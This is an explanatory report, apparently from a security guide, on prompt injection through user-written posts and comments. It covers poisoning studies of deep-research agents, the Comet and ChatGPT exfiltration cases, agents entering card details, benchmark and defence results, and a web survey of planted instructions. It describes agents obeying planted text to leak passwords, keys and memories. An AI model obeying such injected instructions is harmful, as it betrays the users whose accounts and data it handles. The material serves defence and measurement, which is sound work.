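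In Chen and Koudas's tests, ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had returned, mostly from near the top of the list. It cited pages more often when their titles and paragraphs matched the question in meaning. But page properties explained only 2.8% of the differences in citations between pages on the same website, while what the search returned explained 32%. The search results had little in common with Google's or Bing's, so an attacker who checks those rankings may learn little about what ChatGPT will read.

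Next, the software decides how much of each page to use. It may take only the snippet, the extract of about 25 words that a search engine shows under each result. The assistant then never sees a comment outside the snippet, even though the search returned the page. If the software downloads the page, it may split the text into pieces and keep those closest in meaning to the question, which excludes comments about something else. Finally, it may cut the combined text to a fixed length, which removes whatever comes last.

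Suppose that search returns a thread about kettles for 40% of kettle questions. The software downloads the whole thread in half of those cases and otherwise uses a snippet that doesn't include Sam's comment. His comment falls within the part it keeps a quarter of the time:

40% × 50% × 25% = 5%

The thread reaches the assistant for 40% of questions, but Sam's comment does so for only 5%.

### Thirteen words on a Reddit page

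Tingwei Zhang, Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech measured several of these steps in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, the paper that 404 Media covered in June 2026. They studied deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a report with cited sources.

The researchers used 176 questions in 11 groups. Each group covered one topic, such as cancelling an internet contract or finding Mexican food near Austin, in many different wordings. They ran the questions on three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, with search results from Google and text generation by GPT-4o-mini. Before planting anything, they measured how often each page came up:

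recurrence of a page = questions for which the agent retrieved it ÷ questions in the group

Between 17% and 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved were on user-written sites, and more than half of those were on Reddit. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 groups of questions had a user-written page that came up for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group comparing products. One Reddit comment could therefore affect a whole cluster of related questions, because the attacker doesn't need to guess anyone's wording if different wordings lead to the same page.

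For the attack, the researchers picked the user-written page that each agent retrieved most often for each group. They intercepted the search results and added about 13 words recommending a nonexistent business or product to the end of that page's snippet. If the agent's searches didn't return the page, the results were left unaltered. The last column below counts only the runs in which the altered text reached the agent.

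| Agent | Altered text reached the agent | Report named the invention, all runs | Report named the invention, if the text reached the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The 38–51% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from the last column. Over all runs, the rate was 22–37%. OmniThink was the most resistant, probably because it selects only the three pieces of text closest in meaning to each section of its report.

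In a second test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, and the researchers planted about 130 words at the end of three pages per group. The planted words made up less than 4% of everything the agents retrieved, but the agents still named the invention in their reports in 18–31% of runs.

Results varied widely by subject. When the altered text reached them, the agents recommended an invented roadside-assistance company in 45–100% of runs, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency in no more than 30%. Two groups of questions about supplements hardly ever brought up the altered page, because few user-written pages recurred in their search results. After an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of a supplements community said that people were already trying such attacks on their community. The researchers then tested a more varied set of 460 questions adapted from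 Reddit posts about supplements, and Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

These rates are a poor estimate of what an ordinary commenter could achieve. In the main test, the researchers wrote directly into the snippet, but on the web the search engine chooses the snippet and may never include a given comment. They call their placement at the end of the text conservative, which is fair for the whole threads, but getting into a 25-word snippet at all is a big advantage. They also chose their targets from the agents' own searches, which an outsider normally can't see, and picked topics where people often rely on online communities. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and the tests didn't measure how results change over time.

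The study also doesn't show that the attack works on the best-known products. The team couldn't alter what OpenAI's and Google's deep-research tools retrieve without posting planted text publicly, so they only counted those tools' citations. User-written sites made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's tool. 404 Media reported a share of nearly a quarter for deep-research agents, which is higher than the figure for any of the five systems in the paper's current version.

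The simplest defence is to drop user-written sites from the search results. When the researchers tried this with Co-STORM, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still consider losing these sites a significant loss, since an automated score may not reflect the value of first-hand experience.

### Planted claims and planted instructions

The Cornell team's advertisements were planted claims, which are false or promotional statements that mislead through their content, such as a review calling a noisy kettle the quietest on the market. The same comment box accepts both planted claims and planted instructions.

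An assistant that repeats a reviewer's false claim may be working as designed, because the user wanted to know what reviewers think. The damage is mostly limited to its answer on that subject and whatever the user does as a result. But a planted instruction, such as one to send the user's receipts to a stranger, can affect anything the assistant is able to do. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes this as turning polluted data into control over the system.

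Planted instructions and planted claims also need different defences. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages doesn't help with a claim, which contains no instruction to ignore. Comparing several sources might reveal that only one reviewer finds the kettle quiet, but it won't stop the assistant from obeying an instruction it has already read.

The Cornell study's figures for how often planted text reached the agent are relevant to both claims and instructions, because the researchers added the text after the search had chosen the page. Its figures for how often the agent named the invented item apply only to claims, since a model that readily repeats a restaurant tip may still refuse to forward an email.

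Claims also have an advantage over instructions when software selects passages for the assistant to read. Software that selects by meaning is likely to keep "The quietest kettle I've owned" because it resembles a question about quiet kettles. It may discard an instruction about receipts, which doesn't resemble the question, unless the attacker surrounds the instruction with relevant text. Triedman told 404 Media that a snippet very similar to the query can also be particularly convincing to a model.

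### How often AI search cites user-written sites

Outside researchers usually can't see what a commercial assistant reads, so they count the sources it cites. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 120 questions to ten Chinese and English products in March 2026. Reddit was the most-cited site on Google's AI search and Grok, YouTube on Perplexity, and Wikipedia on ChatGPT. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used 11,000 real Google searches. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ranked the sites that several AI search products cited most. The table compares the results of these three studies with those of Chen and Koudas and the Cornell study.

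| Study | Questions | Product | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Products, technology, news and opinion | Ten products combined | Reddit 3.3%, YouTube 2.9% |
| Chen and Koudas | US home internet, June to September 2026 | Gemini | Reddit 13% |
| Huang and colleagues | Real searches on 11 topics | Google AI Overviews | Social media and forums 8.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Real searches on 11 topics | GPT-4o-mini with web search | Social media and forums 0.1% |
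| *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* | Topics often discussed in online communities | Gemini Deep Research | Eight user-written sites 12.1% |
| *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* | Topics often discussed in online communities | OpenAI Deep Research | Eight user-written sites 0.4% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Many answers citing climate and government sites | Several products combined | Wikipedia 3.6%, Reddit 1.6%, YouTube 0.5% |

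How likely an assistant is to read planted text depends heavily on the product. In each of two studies, a Google product cited user-written sites at least 30 times as often as an OpenAI product given the same questions. But the 0.1% figure for OpenAI excludes Wikipedia, which is also user-written and which GPT-4o-mini cited for 49% of the searches. Wikipedia's editors do usually undo bad changes quickly.

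A user-written site can also be among the most cited with only a small share of all citations. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) found that YouTube, Wikipedia and Reddit were the three most-cited sites, yet official, news and specialist sites together received 79–88% of each product's citations. According to the Cornell paper, *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) found that 7–30% of citations for political questions, depending on the model, were to sources outsiders could easily modify.

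Marketing firms have larger datasets, which also show wide variation. *User First Intelligence* (2026) uses data from the marketing firm Ahrefs to rank websites in 11 business sectors, leaving out the sites of companies in each sector. YouTube came first in Google's AI Overviews in most sectors but wasn't in ChatGPT's top five in any.

All these numbers go out of date quickly. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found that the ranking of sites changed from one sample to the next. Chen and Koudas compared 14-day periods to see whether the same pages on a website stayed the most cited. For ChatGPT, periods two weeks apart shared 40% of the variation between pages, but periods ten weeks apart shared only 14%. A page that was an excellent place for a planted comment in July may therefore be useless in September.

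Citations also don't show exactly what an assistant read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating the displayed sources as a complete list of what the system retrieved. A planted instruction can influence an assistant that never cites it, as happened in EchoLeak. A citation of a Reddit thread doesn't show that the model read every comment, and a YouTube citation may refer to the video's description, which only the uploader can write. Citation shares show which sites deserve attention, but a team can't use them directly as the probability that its assistant reads a given comment.

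### The retrieval barrier

Many experiments on prompt injection start with the planted text already in the context. *Rag and Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) was an early attempt to test the whole process, from search to answer. In its tests, a high rank in the search results didn't make an attack reliable, and most attacks succeeded about 40% of the time.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, concentrated on the search step. They studied systems that search a fixed collection of documents by meaning. Such a system converts the question and every document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how closely each document's list points in the same direction as the question's. In their main tests, the model received the five closest documents:

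the model reads a planted document if its similarity to the question is among the five highest

In one study, researchers added a single planted document to each of 11 standard collections, the largest of which contained millions of documents. When the planted document contained only an instruction, the retrieval systems never returned it for an ordinary question. This suggests that experiments can greatly overstate the danger from carelessly planted text if they skip the search step.

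The attack worked far better when the researchers added a short opening to the document and used an automated search to tune that opening to a chosen question. The planted text then reached the model almost every time with each of eight embedding models. The tuning cost as little as $0.21 per question and required only ordinary access to the embedding service. In one test, a user asked a system of several GPT-4o agents to summarise emails on a common subject, and one planted email made the system leak the keys to the user's computer in more than 80% of trials.

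This result applies better to a mailbox or a company's document store than to the open web. Web search engines also rank pages by factors such as how many other sites link to them, and a planted comment is usually a small part of a page rather than a separate document. The attacker also had to choose the question in advance. Because AI search products rewrite questions differently each time, text tuned to one wording might not match the next, although Chang and colleagues didn't test this.

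An attacker who runs his own site may have to promote it in search results, as the operators of scam sites found by the security company Zscaler did. Someone who comments on a page that already ranks well doesn't need to do this, and the comment has to match the user's question only if the software splits the page and selects the most relevant pieces.

### Popular questions and obscure ones

These results support the objection that assistants will never read most planted text. A new post about the best kettle competes with thousands of reviews, magazine tests and shop pages, and only a few of them reach the model.

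The usual reply is that obscure questions have few competing sources. Liu and colleagues tested this on the live web by publishing full articles about an invented concept, an invented product and an existing technology debate. The articles contained harmless claims and were written to suit AI search. The researchers placed them on nine publishing sites that AI search products often cite. Reddit wasn't one of the nine, although it was among the most-cited sites in their survey. In their tests, it was also one of the harder sites for a new account to post on.

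Eight of the ten products cited the articles about the invented concept within a week. From the day a product first cited them, an average of 63% of its answers on the subject cited them and 32% repeated a distinctive detail. Only three products cited the articles about the existing debate during that week, and the corresponding averages for those three were 19% and 3.5%.

The comparison is consistent with the reply but doesn't prove it, because the researchers also asked different kinds of questions about the topics. An invented concept is an extreme case of an obscure subject, since there was nothing else to find about it. For the same reason, nobody except the researchers would have asked about it.

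An attacker who targets a narrow question has a better chance of getting the assistant to read his text, but fewer people ask that question. Suppose 100,000 people ask an assistant which kettle is best, and a planted post has a 0.1% chance of reaching the model each time. The attacker can expect 100 readings. He can also expect 100 if 200 people ask about an unusual fault in one old kettle and the post reaches the model half the time. Those 200 people may be more useful to him if he wants to sell a fake repair service, and they have fewer other sources that might contradict him.

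A comment on an existing page can avoid part of this trade-off. In the Cornell study, altered pages reached the agents most often on popular subjects such as cancelling a contract, because searches kept returning the same threads. So a commenter may do best to target a common question that keeps leading to the same thread, even if an obscure question may be best for an attacker who publishes a new page.

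Where text is planted can matter more than how much is planted. Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of matching articles about little-known places, putting one on a site that AI search often cited and the other on a site it rarely or never cited. The often-cited site produced the first result in all five pairs. On the other sites, it took at least 20 articles before any product picked one up, and 40 articles on the researchers' own WordPress site received no citations within a week.

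How quickly a product updates its stored copies also affects how often assistants read the planted text. The products that cited Liu and colleagues' articles took anywhere from a day to more than five days to start citing them, so a moderator who deletes a comment within an hour may prevent any assistant from reading it through search. Deleting it later is less effective. The researchers removed all their articles after 11 days, but the Chinese assistant Doubao was still citing them four days later, when the researchers stopped checking.

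## Do assistants obey instructions planted in posts and comments?

Researchers have made commercial assistants follow instructions planted in a Reddit post, a Reddit comment and a blog comment. In controlled tests, attack success rates have ranged from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the software around it, how much text the attacker controls and how many attempts the attacker gets.

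### The Comet case

The attack by Chaikin and Sahib on Perplexity's Comet browser, described earlier, required only a Reddit account. The attacker had no access to the user's computer or accounts, but the user's browser was logged in to several sites, and Comet's assistant could use them all. When the user clicked the button for a summary, the assistant took four steps:

1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read their email address.
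2. It started a login to Perplexity with that address, which made Perplexity email a one-time password.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the password.
4. It replied to the attacker's comment with the address and the password.

The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account. The user did nothing after clicking the button.

Browsers normally stop code on one website from reading another, so a script on Reddit can't open someone's Gmail. That protection didn't help here because the assistant was moving between sites with the user's permissions. The attack came from Reddit, and the assistant sent the stolen data back there.

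Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity introduced a fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that a later fix had worked, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. Brave then found that Comet was still partly vulnerable and reported this to Perplexity. Perplexity maintains that it fixed the flaw and knows of no compromised data, according to Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*. The two accounts may be compatible, because a fix can block the text used in a demonstration but fail against different wording. Chaikin and Sahib don't report how often the attack worked before or after each fix, so it's hard to judge how much the fixes helped.

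One of Chaikin and Sahib's recommendations was that browsers should clearly separate the user's instructions from the page's content. In a note on their post, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that nobody had yet found a convincing way to do this inside a language model. He suspected that nobody can build a safe browser extension of this kind, which would be a problem for Brave too, because it was developing its own.

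### A comment on a blog

*HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, describes a similar attack on ChatGPT. The researchers set up blogs with filler articles, planted instructions in the comments, and asked ChatGPT to summarise the pages.

ChatGPT used a separate model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT, to read the page. That model couldn't see the user's saved memories or earlier messages, so it couldn't leak them. But it still obeyed the instructions in the comment, and in the simplest demonstration it added a link to a phishing site at the end of its summary.

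A more elaborate attack got around the separation. The comment made SearchGPT include new instructions in its summary, which then entered the conversation that ChatGPT read. This is second-order writing, because a stranger's words reached ChatGPT as the output of another part of the same product. A display bug hid the instructions from the user. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT obeyed them and leaked private information through image URLs. The attack also exploited a gap in OpenAI's check for unsafe links. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* adds that an attacker could use the same route to read the user's saved memories or add new ones.

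Tenable did most of its research on ChatGPT 4o and confirmed that several demonstrations still worked on ChatGPT 5. OpenAI had fixed some of the problems but not others, according to TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws*.

Tenable warns that attackers could put such comments on popular blogs and news sites. That is plausible, but the researchers owned the blogs in their test. They didn't have to get past a moderator or compete with hundreds of other comments, and they give no success rate. The test shows that a comment could control ChatGPT's answer, but not that an average comment on a busy news site would do so.

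In another test, the researchers built a website about an obscure topic, and ChatGPT found it while answering an ordinary question. The site showed its planted instructions only to SearchGPT. A commenter couldn't do this, because commenters can't choose which visitors see a comment.

### Posts that send agents to another site

An attacker can also use a post to direct an agent to a site he controls, which keeps the most suspicious text off the platform, where moderators might notice it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, using Reddit posts and Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. They gave the agent invented personal details to protect.

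In one test, a post led the agent to a site for a nonexistent refrigerator, and the site asked for credit card details in exchange for technical information. In a second, the site offered a suspicious file described as privacy software. In the third, it supplied an email asking the user's mother for money. The agent entered the card details, downloaded and ran the file, and sent the email in all ten trials of each test. The posts that worked best were the simplest, with no pictures and little explanation of why the agent should leave Reddit.

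When the researchers gave the agent the address of the refrigerator site directly, it didn't reveal the card details in any of ten trials. Li and colleagues conclude that agents trust established platforms. But the Reddit post also told the agent to complete the user's request on the other site, and that instruction might explain the difference regardless of where it was posted. The researchers could have tested this by putting the same instruction on an unknown site.

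If the trials were independent, ten successes in ten trials would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 69%. The refrigerator trials all used the same post, so they show how well that post worked but provide little evidence about posts in general.

Most trials started with the agent already on the post. The researchers also advertised an obscure product that few people would search for, to avoid disrupting real communities. Their results are therefore evidence about whether an agent obeys instructions in a post it is reading, not about how often it would find such a post. The agent was also an early one, and later versions may behave very differently.

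### A test with an ordinary user's powers

Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, argue that many earlier tests gave the attacker unrealistic powers. For example, someone who controls a shop's checkout page can already collect customers' card numbers and doesn't need to hijack an agent. In their benchmark, the attacker is an ordinary user of someone else's site.

The team ran private copies of two sites and filled them with real pages. One was GitLab, where programmers store code and discuss bugs, and the other was a Reddit-like forum. The attacker could open an issue, write a post or add a comment, but couldn't change the page's layout, create pop-ups or edit other people's text, and had no access to the agent's internal workings.

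The user's requests were easy. On GitLab, the user asked the agent to comment on an issue or give it a thumbs-up, and on the forum, to comment on a post or upvote it. The attacker had 12 goals on GitLab and nine on the forum. These ranged from minor ones, such as downvoting a post, to more serious ones, such as deleting the user's project, gaining access to private code and changing the email address on the user's account.

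Pairing each of the 21 goals with two user requests gave 42 scenarios. The researchers tried each scenario with two styles of planted text. One stated the whole instruction on the page, and the other put part of it in a link's address. This made 84 tests for each agent, all starting on the page that contained the planted text.

A language model read each agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the agent had started to pursue the attacker's goal. A separate program checked whether the attacker had achieved it, for instance by looking up the email address on the account. The table shows some of the results.

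| Model | What it read | Defence | Started to obey | Completed the attacker's goal | Completed the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree | None | 32% | 1.2% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree | Warning in system prompt | 17% | 0% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree and screenshot | None | 43% | 3.6% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Screenshots | None | 58% | 6.0% | 56% |
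| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshots | None | 54% | 3.6% | 61% |
| o1 | Accessibility tree | Instruction hierarchy | 86% | 16.7% | 70% |

The agents often started to follow the planted instructions but rarely completed the attacker's goal. OpenAI's o1 started in 72 of its 84 tests and finished in 14. GPT-4o with screenshots started in 36 and finished in 3.

The researchers examined a set of GPT-4o's runs by hand and found that in nearly half of them, the agent's first action helped the attacker. After that, it sometimes returned to the user's request, but it also often got confused and clicked on things that helped neither the user nor the attacker. The researchers call this "security through incompetence". The agents also struggled on a set of harder tasks without any planted text, where o1 completed 21% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2%.

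This protection may disappear as agents improve. The o1 agent did best on the harder tasks and also completed the most attacks. A more capable agent that starts following planted instructions will probably complete the attack more often, although its developer may also have trained it to ignore them. The WASP rates could therefore be too high or too low for a current model.

The attacker also had an advantage in the main tests because the planted text mentioned the user's exact request, which a stranger on a forum would usually have to guess. The researchers tried generic text on two agents that had a warning in their system prompts. GPT-4o started to obey in 7% of tests, compared with 23% when the text mentioned the request, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 32%, compared with 50%. GPT-4o still completed 1.2% of the attacks, while Claude's completion rate fell from 3.6% to zero. Guessing may be easier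 on some pages, since someone who opens an assistant beside a long thread probably wants a summary.

The warning helped GPT-4o more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which still started to obey in 50% of tests. The instruction hierarchy, in which models learn to give tool output the lowest rank, gave surprisingly little protection. GPT-4o-mini started to obey in 54% of tests when the page arrived as tool output under this hierarchy, and in 35% when it arrived in the ordinary way. The two versions of the agent also used different software, so the hierarchy may not have caused the increase.

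WASP matches a real commenter's situation more closely than most benchmarks do. But it covers only two sites, and the researchers wrote the planted text by hand and didn't revise it after failures. Its rates apply to an attacker who knows a lot about the user's request but makes little effort.

### Tests that give the attacker a whole source

Many studies use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's tools for banking, travel, office work and workplace chat. Chen and colleagues used it in the tests described earlier and let the attacker replace the entire content of one source. They tested three recent models besides DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their automated rewriting raised the success rate from 11.6% to 17.5% for GLM-5.1, from 16.1% to 26.5% for MiniMax-M2.7 and from 26.3% to 32.4% for Qwen3.5-27B.

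The difference was much larger on another benchmark, InjectAgent. Its fixed texts succeeded in at most 4% of cases with each of the four models, while the rewritten texts succeeded in 33–90%. A developer who tested with only the fixed texts would have thought all four models were nearly immune.

Russinovich found similar variation in September 2026. On AgentDojo, five openly available models without defences did what the attacker wanted in 10–49% of cases. An automated attacker that adapted its text raised the success rate to 67% and 73% on the two models he studied most closely.

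These rates are much higher than the completion rates in WASP, but the attacker's greater write access is only one possible reason. The two benchmarks tested different models, and an AgentDojo agent can carry out an attack by calling a simulated tool, while a WASP agent has to find the right buttons on a working website. To measure the effect of write access alone, researchers would need to show the same agent the same planted text twice, once as a whole page and once as a single comment among many.

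### Recent figures from developers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its own models. The table combines these with results from Gray Swan, an outside security firm. "Safeguards" means protection added around the model, and a dash means the setting is unclear.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 1 | – | 4.7% |
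| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 10 | – | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 100 | – | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic, browser | 100 per environment | Off | 8.0% of attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic, browser | 100 per environment | On | 1.4% of attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, screen use | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, screen use | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
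| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, screen use | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | – | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | – | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, browser | 129 scenarios | – | 0% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Gray Swan results for Opus 4.5, along with rates as high as 92% for competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The browser results for Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic. VentureBeat reports the figures for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

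The table's most recent results, for Opus 5 in July 2026, come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic also says that, in its agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection. The headline is too optimistic, because the same article reports a 2.0% attack success rate in Gray Swan's more general test. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but it would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks. They aren't, because attackers can look for situations that the developer didn't test.

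The same model can also have very different attack success rates in different products. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. A developer who uses the model to read forum pages through a graphical interface can't rely on the coding result.

The improved safeguards in Anthropic's browser test reduced the attack success rate for every model Anthropic reported. The rate fell from 13.8% to 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 12.0% to 2.4% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. These rates are the share of all attacks the model encountered that succeeded, so at a rate of 1.4%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts can still expect one or two successes.

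### Why the number of attempts matters

Gray Swan measured an attack success rate against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the formula for repeated readings would give 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The shortfall suggests that the attempts weren't independent. Some kinds of attack probably succeeded quickly while others kept failing, so extra attempts helped the attacker less and less.

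The one-attempt rate is a reasonable estimate of how often an attacker succeeds with a single planted instruction. The rate after many attempts is more relevant to an attacker who keeps changing the text until something works.

A comment on a popular page doesn't fit neatly into either category. The assistant sees the same text each time it reads the comment, but the attacker may have used his own account to test different texts on a private page and published only the one that worked best. That text may succeed far more often than the one-attempt rate suggests, at least until the developer updates the model.

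Testing an attack before posting it helps only so much, because the attacker doesn't know exactly what other users will ask or what else their assistants will have read, and the company may notice an account that repeatedly tests attacks. Even so, a developer who quotes only the one-attempt rate is assuming that attackers don't test and revise their instructions before posting them.

### Defences that fail against new attacks

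A defence can look effective in a test if the attacker never adapts to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence. Most of these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

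In one method, a language model proposed planted texts, and software tested them against the defended system. The most successful texts became the starting point for the next round. The researchers also trained a model to write attacks by rewarding it when they succeeded, and ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

Two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its own rules. The table shows results for several defences that target prompt injection.

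| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text to show the model which parts to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate program to flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
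| PIGuard | Uses another program of the same kind | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. These figures were accurate for the attacks tested but misleading about others, because a defence can recognise a small set of known attacks without being able to resist different ones.

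Many successful injections presented the attacker's request as a routine step in the user's own task. Repeating the user's request to the model doesn't help much against these, because the model already treats the attacker's step as part of that request. A filter may also miss them, because text that reads like a note about company procedure doesn't look hostile. A filter strict enough to catch such notes would also block many honest ones.

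People were still better at this than software. In a selected group of tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the competition's many participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. A lone commenter would probably succeed less often.

The study tested whether anyone could break these defences, not how much work it would take. The attackers had a lot of computing power, and their automated search received the filters' confidence scores, which a stranger on Reddit normally wouldn't see. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are useful against careless or opportunistic attackers. A defence that adds a week of testing can make many attacks unprofitable under the earlier economic calculation, even if a determined attacker can eventually defeat it.

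Some newer defences have undergone stronger tests. Russinovich's CounterSteer finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that makes the model treat outside text as an instruction, then weakens that pattern wherever the model reads tool output. This reduced the adaptive attacker's success rates from 67% and 73% to 17.5% and 18.8%. The models kept 93–100% of their normal usefulness in his main tests, though performance fell further on some tasks that required reasoning about the retrieved text.

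CounterSteer was weaker when the attacker changed only a detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email. It resisted 13 of 18 such attacks. Only someone who runs the model can install it. Russinovich was also testing his own invention, so an independent attempt to break it would be valuable.

### Choosing a rate for a comment

There is no published figure for the "obeyed" column of an exposure table. How often assistants obey planted instructions in everyday use depends on what attackers write, what users ask for and which version of the model is running. Demonstrations don't measure these factors, and benchmarks fix them in advance.

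WASP comes closest to testing a planted forum post or review, because its attacker has only an ordinary user's write access. Its agents completed the attacker's goal in about 1% of tests or fewer when the attack used generic text and the system prompt included a warning. But those agents are old, and nobody refined the attacks. More recent results for Opus 5 suggest a rate of 2% or less even after several attempts, but other models did much worse under adaptive attack.

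It is therefore sensible to calculate exposure for a range of obedience rates. In the shopping example, customer reviews had an exposure of £30,000 per million tasks when the assistant could read the user's email and obeyed 2% of planted instructions. That exposure falls to £1,500 at a rate of 0.1% and rises to £750,000 at 50%, which is realistic for a poorly defended model facing a practised attacker. If the rate changes by the same factor for every source, the sources still rank in the same order, so the team can still decide which to deal with first.

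The team can narrow the range by testing its own assistant on a private copy of a page it often reads. The testers should write only where a real commenter could, leave the other comments in place and give the assistant dummy accounts with its usual permissions. They should also rewrite planted instructions that fail, record whether the assistant finishes the attacker's task or only starts it, and repeat the test whenever the model or the software around it changes, because either change can make old results unreliable.

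## Are attackers using posts and comments today?

Strangers do plant instructions for AI systems in posts and comments, but the ones researchers have found are few and mostly crude. The largest published search of the web found such instructions on 127 of 1.2 billion pages. But that search left out most social media, so nobody outside the platforms knows how common they are where posting is easiest.

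### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari and colleagues released their study in April 2026. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. A host is a single site name, such as shop.example.com. From research papers, security reports and published demonstrations, they compiled 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. Their software found 27,860 matches.

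More than half of the matches were harmless, because tutorials, news articles and security blogs quote the same phrases. To filter these out, the researchers grouped matches that shared a phrase, surrounding text and position on the page, so they could judge many copies at once. They examined a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn what harmless matches looked like. For the rest, they asked whether the text worked as an instruction to a machine or only described one. Two reviewers split the collection and cross-checked 200 entries from each half. They accepted every match in an HTTP header, because such phrases have no ordinary reason to be there.

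This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000.

### Who wrote them

The team then sorted the instructions by author:

| Author | Planted instructions | Pages | Hosts | Average per host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 (63%) | 54 |
| Listed contributor, such as an employer or seller | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 (9%) | 85 |
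| User, in a post or comment | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 (28%) | 3 |

Users wrote fewer than 2% of the instructions but were responsible for 28% of the affected hosts. The figures differ so much because an operator can add one line to a site's template or server settings and have it appear on every page. More than half of the operators' instructions were in HTTP headers, which work this way. A commenter's text normally appears on only one page. By contrast, a single job board or marketplace can host thousands of adverts by different listed contributors.

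The 1.8% is the better guide to what an assistant would encounter if it read archived pages at random, where almost all the planted instructions would come from operators and listed contributors. The 28% is more useful for judging how many of the affected sites got the text from their visitors, but it is a share of the hosts where the team found something, not of all sites. Neither figure shows how many people planted instructions, since a forum with one hostile commenter and a forum with 50 each count as one host, and one person may have posted on several forums.

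### What the instructions asked for

The team also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which raised the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts. These searches looked specifically for planted instructions, so they can't show how common these are, but they give a fuller picture of what people plant them to do. Some instructions had more than one purpose.

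| Purpose | Planted instructions | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Exposing bots | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

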